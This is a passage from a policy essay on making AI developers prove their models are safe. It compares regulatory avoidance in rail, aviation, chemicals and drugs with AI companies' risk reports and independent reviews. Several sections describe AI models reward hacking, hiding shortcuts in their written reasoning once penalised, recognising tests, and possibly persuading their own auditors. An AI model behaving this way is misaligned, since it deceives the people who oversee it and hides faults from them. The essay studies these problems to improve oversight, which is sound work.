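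Assessors are in a much stronger position than the people in these experiments, whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. An assessor may have months to consider a safety case, can check its claims against the evidence and can consult other specialists. Knowledge of the issue gave participants only a little protection, as AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This difference probably understates how well an expert assessor could resist, because professional training and access to the model are quite different from knowledge of a political issue.

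The experiments also measured whether people changed their opinions, not whether they reached the right answer. Persuasive writing could help an assessor if it made a sound argument easier to follow. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that an AI system with its own aims could influence the people auditing it. Under a duty to prove safety, this could happen if the system helped write its own safety case.

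The effect of AI drafting on safety investment depends on whether it helps weak cases more than strong ones. In the earlier example of a developer's choice, a strong assessor accepted a persuasive case for an unchanged model with probability 0.3, so drafting that case yielded 25. With all the reforms in place, building a safer system yielded 50. If AI raised the unchanged model's probability of acceptance to 0.6, drafting would yield 55 and safety investment would no longer be the best choice. But if the developer could also spend 5 on AI drafting for the safer system, raising its probability of acceptance from 0.8 to 0.95, building it would yield 60 and become the best choice again.

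## Statistical evidence on avoiding coverage and relocating

Better assessors can't assess a system that its developer never submits. Some factories in the Gujarat experiment claimed that the audit rule did not cover them, and in the invented example of a developer's choice, staying below the threshold was the most profitable response to a strong assessor. Evidence from other industries shows that companies do avoid demanding rules, but it is often hard to tell how many do, or whether they change their behaviour or only how they describe it.

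### Railway changes that companies call minor

A European rule lets railway companies decide which of their changes to equipment, procedures and organisation are "significant". A company applies six criteria, including how serious a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether it could be reversed. If the company decides the change is significant, it must follow a set method of risk assessment and appoint an independent assessor. Otherwise it only has to keep a record that justifies its decision.

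*Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018), a review by the European Union Agency for Railways, estimates that companies class only 2 to 5 per cent of changes as significant. The estimate comes from a questionnaire, not a count of changes. The agency sent the questionnaire to 115 organisations (national safety authorities, bodies that certify maintenance companies, and assessors), and 38 replied. It did not question railway companies about their own decisions. Assessors don't examine the changes that companies class as non-significant, so most respondents probably had to guess the total. Assessors also earn fees from significant changes, which gives them a reason to think that companies declare too few.

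A low figure would be unremarkable if most changes really are minor. Suppose a railway makes 1,000 changes a year and classes 40 as significant. If those are the only significant ones, it hasn't avoided any assessments, but if 200 are significant, at least 160 of them went without independent assessment. The survey doesn't show which is the case because nobody re-examined a sample of the changes. However, Jovicic was surprised to find that a few long-established companies class almost every safety-related change as significant, so the criteria evidently leave a lot to the company's judgement.

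Many companies also misunderstood the method. The agency estimated, without much confidence, that no more than 10 to 15 per cent of train operators, track managers and maintenance companies understood it well and applied it correctly. Different people in the same company could reach opposite decisions about the same change. But confusion alone should produce mistakes in both directions, and nearly all of these decisions favoured the cheaper option. Companies in countries used to formal risk assessment also declared about the same share of changes significant as companies in countries that had traditionally relied on detailed rules. If confusion were the main cause, those in the more experienced countries should have declared more.

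The respondents mostly blamed avoidance. They said companies classed changes as non-significant to escape the formal process and the assessor, which many regarded as expensive bureaucracy. Companies also feared exposing internal problems, even though assessors must keep what they learn confidential. Written justifications were usually poor or missing, and many companies treated the duty to keep adequate records as "permission to do nothing". Avoidance is therefore probably common, but the survey can't show how many changes should have had an assessor and didn't.

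Even companies that appointed an assessor often did so only after finishing the design, when it was too late to change much. Some backdated documents to satisfy the law.

A company can avoid the assessor without neglecting safety. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, and the Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2023) strongly recommends using the same method for non-significant changes, though companies may leave out the independent assessment. Dacre and Lane (2014), in *Managing Change*, had pointed out that other British laws require a risk assessment anyway, so a company that used the European method only for significant changes would need two processes. A company that followed this advice would do most of the safety work, but nobody outside it would have to check the results.

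Some of the agency's respondents wanted the law to list changes that always count as significant, or at least to require an assessor to check each company's classification. An AI regulator would face the same choice if developers had to decide whether an updated model differed enough from an accepted one to need a new safety case.

### Bunching at 50 employees

A numerical threshold leaves less to a company's judgement than a word like "significant" does, and it makes avoidance easier to measure. Economists look for bunching, an unusually large number of firms just below the threshold. They estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule, usually by fitting a smooth curve to sizes well away from the threshold, and compare this with the actual number. If a rule applies from 50 employees, and the curve predicts 500 firms with 49 employees but there are 800, the rule probably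 explains most of the extra 300.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) applied this method to French tax records. A French firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and meet several other obligations. In the records, the number of firms spikes at 49 employees and drops sharply at 50. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47.

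There were also fewer large firms than expected, even well above the line. The number of firms with *n* employees is normally proportional to *n*^(−β), and β was about 1.8 in these data. Above the threshold the curve kept its shape, but it was lower by a factor *T*. If the obligations act like a tax that multiplies the cost of labour by τ, then

*T* = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)),

where θ measures how quickly output grows as a firm adds workers. Garicano and colleagues took θ to be 0.8 and estimated τ at 1.023, which makes *T* about 0.91. In other words, there were about 9 per cent fewer firms of each size above the line than the curve for smaller firms implied, and an extra labour cost of 2.3 per cent would explain the gap. With θ at 0.5, explaining the same gap would take an extra cost of 5.9 per cent. The firm counts can't settle which value of θ is right.

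Garicano and colleagues estimate that the French rules cost 3.4 per cent of GDP in total, mainly because wages could not fall enough to offset the extra cost and unemployment rose instead. If wages were fully flexible, the rules would cost 1.3 per cent of GDP, nearly all of it firms' spending on compliance. Only 0.02 per cent of GDP would be lost because firms were the wrong size. Avoidance may therefore do little economic damage under a labour rule, but under a safety rule it can leave a hazard that nobody has examined.

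Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, inferred much lower costs from the same discontinuity. In their model, a firm that crosses the threshold pays a one-off cost of about one year of an average employee's salary, plus a payroll tax of 0.04 per cent. They estimated that removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 per cent. Garicano and colleagues object that firms that had already passed 50 employees, and so had paid any one-off cost, still clustered at 49.

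Both estimates use the sizes that firms reported in their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated firm size from social security records, which cover each employee individually, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Many firms had apparently grown past the 50-employee threshold but reported that they had not. The share that under-reported by exactly one employee jumped at a true size of 50, the share that under-reported by exactly two jumped at 51, and so on, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

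Officials had little reason to check the number of employees on the tax return, because it usually had no effect on the tax. But reporting a false number seems to have helped firms escape their other obligations. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 per cent to 60 per cent when the reported size reached 50, but did not jump when the size calculated from social security records reached 50. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalent employees had not sent the government a report of a works council election.

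Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting was unlikely to explain much, since firms faced heavy penalties and France employed about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Askenazy and colleagues reply that those inspectors look for undeclared workers, not for errors in a box on the tax return. Askenazy and colleagues explain the spike more convincingly, but their explanation does not settle how much the rules cost a firm that obeys them.

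Bunching just below a training-compute threshold would be similarly ambiguous. Developers might be training smaller models or reporting false figures. A regulator could tell which only with records from someone else, such as the company that rented them the computers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A company can also design a product to fit a convenient legal category. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to switch to the 737 MAX without training in a flight simulator. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes "Level B" training, which requires no simulator, as a design objective. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each plane it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training, according to AirInsight. CBS News puts the possible total cost to Boeing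 at up to $400 million.

MCAS, new software that could automatically push the plane's nose down, put the plan at risk. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* reports that in 2013 Boeing employees described MCAS as an addition to an existing system, which would attract less scrutiny than a new one. Boeing later redesigned the software and, within hours of getting approval for the redesign, asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing record lists an internal email from August 2016 that used five exclamation marks to announce the approval of Level B training. In both later crashes, a failed sensor set off MCAS.

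Boeing could not avoid certification, which an airliner needs to carry passengers, but it avoided a more expensive requirement within the certification system. Keeping aircraft similar can improve safety because pilots make fewer mistakes with controls they know, so wanting to avoid retraining was not unreasonable in itself. The danger came from describing a new function as part of an old one to regulators and pilots who relied on that description. Like the inquiries into Ladbroke Grove and Nimrod, this one case can't show how common the practice is.

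### Chemical files with missing data

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, has put the burden of proof on producers since 2007. A company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance per year without first registering it with the European Chemicals Agency and supplying data on its hazards. The law requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and from 10 tonnes the company must assess whether people can use the substance safely. Each company counts its own tonnage, so two importers that bring in nine tonnes each have to provide less data than one that brings in 18. Polymers, which include most plastics, do not need registration, although the chemicals used to make them generally do. Companies can also get a five-year exemption for substances they use in research and development.

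A company can't legally sell a covered substance without a registration, so it has a strong reason to file something, but what it files is often inadequate. In 2018 the agency found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the files it checked in detail. It had chosen many of those files because they looked doubtful, so the figure overstates the problem. But scientists at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened more broadly the files for substances above 1,000 tonnes and found that more than half failed at least one requirement.

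Some of these gaps reflect honest disagreement. Under REACH, companies may test on animals only as a last resort, so they often argue that results for a similar substance are good enough, and the agency may not accept the comparison. Companies also have little to fear from a poor file at first, because the agency registers a substance after checking only that the file is complete. It later examines the quality of the data in a sample of files, which originally had to cover at least 5 per cent of them. The EU raised that minimum to 20 per cent in 2020. REACH therefore requires companies to supply evidence of safety but lets them start selling before anyone has judged it. A default-halt rule for AI would work the same way if the regulator had so few assessors that it accepted any complete safety case.

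### Drug approval after 1962

Before 1962, a company in the United States could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the review. The 1962 amendments required the company to wait for approval and to show that the drug was effective as well as safe.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the 1962 amendments had reduced innovation. He used the relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs before 1962 to predict that companies would have introduced about 40 drugs a year without the amendments. The actual number fell to about 16. Peltzman attributed the difference to the amendments and concluded that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from being protected against useless ones.

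Other causes may explain much of the fall, because companies were also finding it harder to discover drugs in countries without the American rules. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the amendments, then the amendments roughly halved the productivity of American research. But Britain introduced its own safety review in 1964, so this comparison may understate the effect.

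Peltzman probably also underrated the benefits. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Thomas later found that small companies suffered most of the decline in innovation, while the largest gained sales because they had fewer new competitors. A duty to prove safety could likewise help the biggest AI developers even as it raised their costs.

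None of these studies measures safety investment. The number of new drugs falls both when a company abandons a dangerous product and when it abandons a good one because the trials would cost too much.

Drug companies have moved much of their testing abroad. In 2009 Seth Glickman and colleagues reported that the 20 largest American drug companies were running about a third of their late-stage trials entirely outside the United States. Lower costs and easier recruitment of patients explain part of this, so the shift does not isolate companies' response to regulation. The move made oversight harder. The inspector general of the US health department found that 80 per cent of the applications the FDA approved in 2008 contained foreign data, while the FDA had inspected fewer than 1 per cent of the foreign trial sites. But companies that moved trials abroad still needed FDA approval to sell their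 drugs to Americans.

### When production moves

Environmental rules provide better statistical evidence on relocation because governments have tightened them at different times and in different places. These rules usually regulate how a factory operates rather than what it sells, so a company can move the factory abroad and keep its customers.

Rema Hanna estimated in a 2010 paper that when Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act, the tighter rules led affected American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by about 5 per cent and their foreign output by about 9 per cent. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found in 2008 that when an American industry's pollution control costs rose by 1 per cent, its net imports rose by about 0.2 per cent from Mexico and 0.4 per cent from Canada. These effects are large enough to matter but too small to indicate mass relocation.

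Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues examined data from 2007 to 2014 on 1,122 multinational companies and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had led them to shift emissions out of Europe. Carbon prices were low for much of that period, and many factories received free permits, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a much more expensive rule.

When work is easy to move, a strict rule can shift part of the harm to another country, as happened with battery recycling. In 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air by 90 percent. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that recycling of used batteries shifted to Mexico, and that more babies near the Mexican plants were born underweight.

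Relocating costs a company more when its equipment or staff are hard to move, as it did offshore for fixed platforms compared with floating rigs. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier found a similar difference in manufacturing, where pollution costs had a larger effect on imports in industries whose plants were easier to move.

Whether a company relocates usually depends most on whether it must still satisfy the rule to sell its product. Suppose a company earns 100 a year worldwide, including 40 in the country that has the rule. Complying would cost 30 a year, and operating from abroad would cost an extra 10. If the rule covers only production in that country, the company keeps 90 by leaving and 70 by staying, so it leaves. If the rule also covers everything sold there, as drug approval does, leaving without complying would forfeit the 40 too and leave the company with only 50, so it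 does better to comply. But if the country provided only 15 of its income, the company would keep 75 by abandoning that market, and would leave even under the stricter rule.

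## What AI developers have written and spent so far

No AI developer has yet needed a regulator to accept a safety case. But the leading developers have promised since 2023 to justify their models' safety, and some have been legally required to report on it since 2025. A duty to prove safety would apply to these companies, so their conduct is more relevant than that of oil companies or chemical producers. But it is a weak guide to how they would behave if releases were halted by default, because nobody outside these companies could stop a release when the justification was poor.

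### Promises to stop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the strongest commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Later versions also required Anthropic, once its models could automate enough AI research, to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 barred the release of any model that OpenAI still rated a "high" risk after adding safeguards. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and in September 2025 it described reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of the framework's danger levels.

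These promises were a kind of default-halt rule, but each company wrote its own and could rewrite it. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It replaced this with a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports Anthropic discusses how dangerous its models are and how much they add to the danger from other companies' models. It did not commit to comprehensive outside review, only to working towards it.

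A company that promises to pause gives up little until its safeguards fall behind. Suppose breaking the promise would do the company 20 units of harm through lost trust. It will keep the promise if pausing would do 10 units of harm, but will break or rewrite it if competition raises the harm from pausing to 40. Anthropic's reversal fits this pattern and suggests that a voluntary halt is a poor substitute for a legal one when competition is strong. The promise may still have changed what Anthropic did while it was in force.

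### Filters against biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI had both written policies that tied stricter safeguards to a danger level, and in 2025 both applied such safeguards without proof that a model had reached it. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that included classifiers, programs that detect and block conversations about making biological and similar weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July, when it released an agent that could carry out tasks on a computer.

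These are probably the clearest cases in which a promise led AI companies to invest in safety. The companies had other reasons to act, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, so the promises may not fully explain the investment. Engineers also knew how to build such filters, much as offshore engineers knew how to build a refuge.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months in Anthropic's exchanges with contractors, or about 400,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded the verdict it had given in February. The number of exchanges doesn't show whether any contractor asked for dangerous help, so it can't be used to measure harm. But the lapse resembles the neglect that inspectors found on North Sea platforms. In Anthropic's favour, it reported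 the problem itself, and a company that must report every few months has a regular reason to check.

### Longer and earlier reports

Google's reporting has changed a great deal since April 2025, when it published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan quote an AI governance expert who called the report "meager" and "worrisome". PauseAI, a campaign group, alleges in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke promises Google made to governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

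Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it describes tests by outside organisations. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to assess the same four risks. Google's own framework already included most of them, so the overlap does not prove that the law led to the report. But a reporting duty would probably change documents first, and the report's length alone does not show whether Google also did more safety work.

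In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, and argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and agreed with the assessment. In early 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic revised it during the review. Over the same period, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents the companies were using internally.

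### One risk report and its reviewers

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that a model that couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher couldn't fully automate AI research, and that the automation of AI research would probably be an early sign of automation in other dangerous fields. Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

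The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45 per cent.

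Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to ask what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the high answers can bias a survey even without pressure. Suppose two of the five had misread the question, and two of the other eleven had misread it too and really thought the model was good enough. The true number would still be five, but correcting only the high answers would reduce the count to three.

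METR also thought the wording might lead staff towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

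METR's most important objection was that even if full automation of research was unlikely, the risk might not be low. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on people having used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have rated some of the faults "critical", meaning serious enough for it to disagree with the conclusion.

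Under a default-halt rule, an assessor could not have used evidence from months of public release to decide whether to permit that release. The assessor would have had to reject the case, ask for better tests or allow a limited trial. Any of these would have given Anthropic a stronger reason to improve its evidence than a critical review published in May, when the model was already on sale.

The review led to a correction. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear, and prepared a second version of its review that dropped two of its nine objections. METR reported changes to the text but none to the model or its safeguards. Offshore, about a tenth of HSE's queries led to tangible improvements. At that rate, nine objections would produce no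 improvements about 39 per cent of the time (0.9^9). One review is therefore too little evidence to conclude that outside criticism never improves AI systems, especially as METR had no power to require changes.

### A threshold too close to call

In the next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic made eight claims about misaligned models. For example, it claimed that its models were "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" to have escaped notice, and that Anthropic was "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if it had gone unnoticed. The report also lists reasons the assessment might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

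A regulator would need to turn these words into numbers before comparing them with a limit. Suppose the three claims are independent and leave chances of 20, 5 and 40 per cent that things go wrong. Multiplying these chances gives a risk of 1 in 250. Chances of 5, 1 and 25 per cent give a risk of 1 in 8,000. These percentages are invented, but both sets are reasonable readings of the words, and both resulting risks exceed the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues gave for loss of control.

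Numerical claims can also be disputed. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it found a true figure above two plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times.

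METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR then made its own assessment and estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. If a legal duty took effect when the rate of improvement doubled, this evidence could not show whether the duty applied.

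The answer would also depend on whether the law counted all of the acceleration or only the part caused by AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI alone has raised the speed by a factor of 1.8, which is below the threshold. A company with a strong reason to stay below the threshold could defend counting only AI's share without saying anything false.

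### How training can spoil the evidence

The reasoning a model writes out before answering is one source of evidence about its intentions. Developers read this text, often with another AI model's help, to catch reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how the developer scores its work. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the test instead of fixing the bug.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for such shortcuts. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

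The model may also have been cheating more. According to a passage from Google's full report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. If hacking rose by that much, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260, and silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459. Someone who counted how often the model discussed hacking would have reported a large improvement, while someone relying on the reasoning to catch individual hacks would have gone from missing about one in nine to missing more than one in three.

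Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring system could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the mechanism is simple. Training rewarded reasoning that looked clean, and the model could earn that reward by writing less about a shortcut.

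A duty to prove safety could lead developers to cause this problem deliberately. If an assessor accepts models whose reasoning contains few signs of cheating, a developer can improve its chances by training the model not to show them. This makes the model harder to check but its safety case look better. Google cited the accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator could make avoiding such penalties a condition of acceptance, and could ask developers to record which tests they used in training so that the assessor can give the results of those tests less weight.

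Even without such training, a model may be able to control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because researchers had not yet created the benchmark for it. An assessor at the time would have had no reason to ask about this ability.

### The objection from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their main criticism is that AI researchers mostly write a safety case after building the model, so the argument amounts to saying that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. They write that aviation engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence.

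Supporters often recommend safety cases for AI because other industries have used them. Feakins and colleagues reply that if AI developers borrow the name but leave out the methods, the record of those industries no longer supports using safety cases for AI. They warn that the result could be what Haddon-Cave called paper safety.

They also find smaller faults. One published template bases its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on test results, without an argument connecting the two. Another proposal recommends examining a "risk case" alongside the safety case, although Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace the safety case.

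Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before training, keep a log of them, reduce each one as far as possible and record who accepts the remaining risk. They sketch a safety case that addresses deception and dangerous weapons knowledge and covers development, release and later monitoring. Their approach would make safety investment more likely, because a developer that considers a hazard before training can still change the training data. Once a model is finished, adding filters is usually cheaper than starting again.

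The sketch draws its evidence from existing studies, so it shows how to organise an argument but does not solve the technical problems. Feakins and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models, reduced a measure of deceptive behaviour from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the fall. With better engineering practice, developers would record this doubt clearly, but they would still need better science to resolve it.

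They also suggest using the ALARP test when a hazard is so severe that even a tiny probability seems intolerable. But experts would disagree far more here than they did at the Ladbroke Grove inquiries. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by one in a million. It prevents 8,000 expected deaths, so at £2 million per death prevented it is worth £16 billion. Anyone who put the reduction at one in a billion would value the safeguard at only £16 million.

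Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, disagrees most sharply. He thinks that asking researchers to write a safety case encourages them to argue that a model is safe, when they should be looking for evidence both for and against that. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case requires gathering evidence about risks throughout development. Leveson and Wilkinson disagree about much the same thing.

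Anthropic's August report partly addresses the complaint about timing. One of its arguments concerns how Anthropic trained the models, and another draws on experiments with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour. Anthropic also describes a review that takes place before its staff start using a model. All this moves the assessment somewhat earlier, although Anthropic still judges its own case.

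### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR roughly the access its own employees have. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

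*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It gave up the right to veto METR's publications, but can remove information in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data and details of its model designs. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

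OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these terms with those of two earlier reviews.

| Review | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February report | Private supplement and written answers | Veto and redaction |
| METR on misalignment in Anthropic's August report | Internal version of the report only | Veto and redaction |
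| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Redaction in set categories, no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in the two earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out the second, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They made only minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

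Deeper access led to more secrecy in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the terms of the work, which METR started in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but often can't check the evidence behind them.

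The assessment was also small. The equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked on it full-time for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year, and held around 15 interviews. By comparison, ONR held about 600 technical meetings on the design of the EPR reactor. A reactor assessment covers far more subjects, but an AI regulator that had to decide on every major model would still need many more people than METR assigned.

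SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank cannot send its examiners away, but Gyges notes that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time.

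METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, which removes one of the pressures that led auditors in Gujarat to invent readings. It has also published findings that embarrassed the company. But in each case it agreed that the overall risk was low. METR may have been right, but its agreement means nobody has seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

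Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and recommended that it do so next time.

### Counting safety investment

The Aberdeen researchers could compare offshore companies' yearly spending on engineering and on safety cases. AI developers have not published comparable figures, so outsiders have to rely on rough substitutes.

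OpenAI made the most specific promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new alignment team over the next four years. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to that amount. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the total grew. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units in 2023, gave the team 5 a year and tripled its total every year, the team's share would have fallen from 5 per cent in the first year to about 0.2 per cent in the fourth.

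Estimates of safety staff are better for the whole field than for any one company. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field for several years, estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The number in other AI safety work, such as policy, grew faster, from about 100 to 500. These totals include universities and nonprofits, and much of the policy work has nothing to do with compliance, so they don't show that companies preferred documents to research.

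Counting safety staff inside a developer is harder because many jobs serve two purposes. Engineers who protect a model from theft reduce a catastrophic risk and also guard a trade secret. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and easier to sell. Suppose a company has 100 alignment researchers, 80 security engineers and 120 people who deal with abusive users. It can truthfully report a safety staff of either 100 or 300. If it hires 50 people to write safety cases after a new law takes effect and includes them in the count, its reported safety staff will grow even if it runs no new experiments.

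Papers are easier to count than spending. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. But companies choose what to publish, and a single paper may represent a week's work or a year's. A developer that kept a useful method secret to get its proof of safety accepted before its rivals' would seem to be investing less than it was.

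In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants that December. Both announcements followed the voluntary commitments that leading developers made at the White House in July, so political pressure may have helped prompt them. The sums were tiny compared with the billions these companies were spending on their models.

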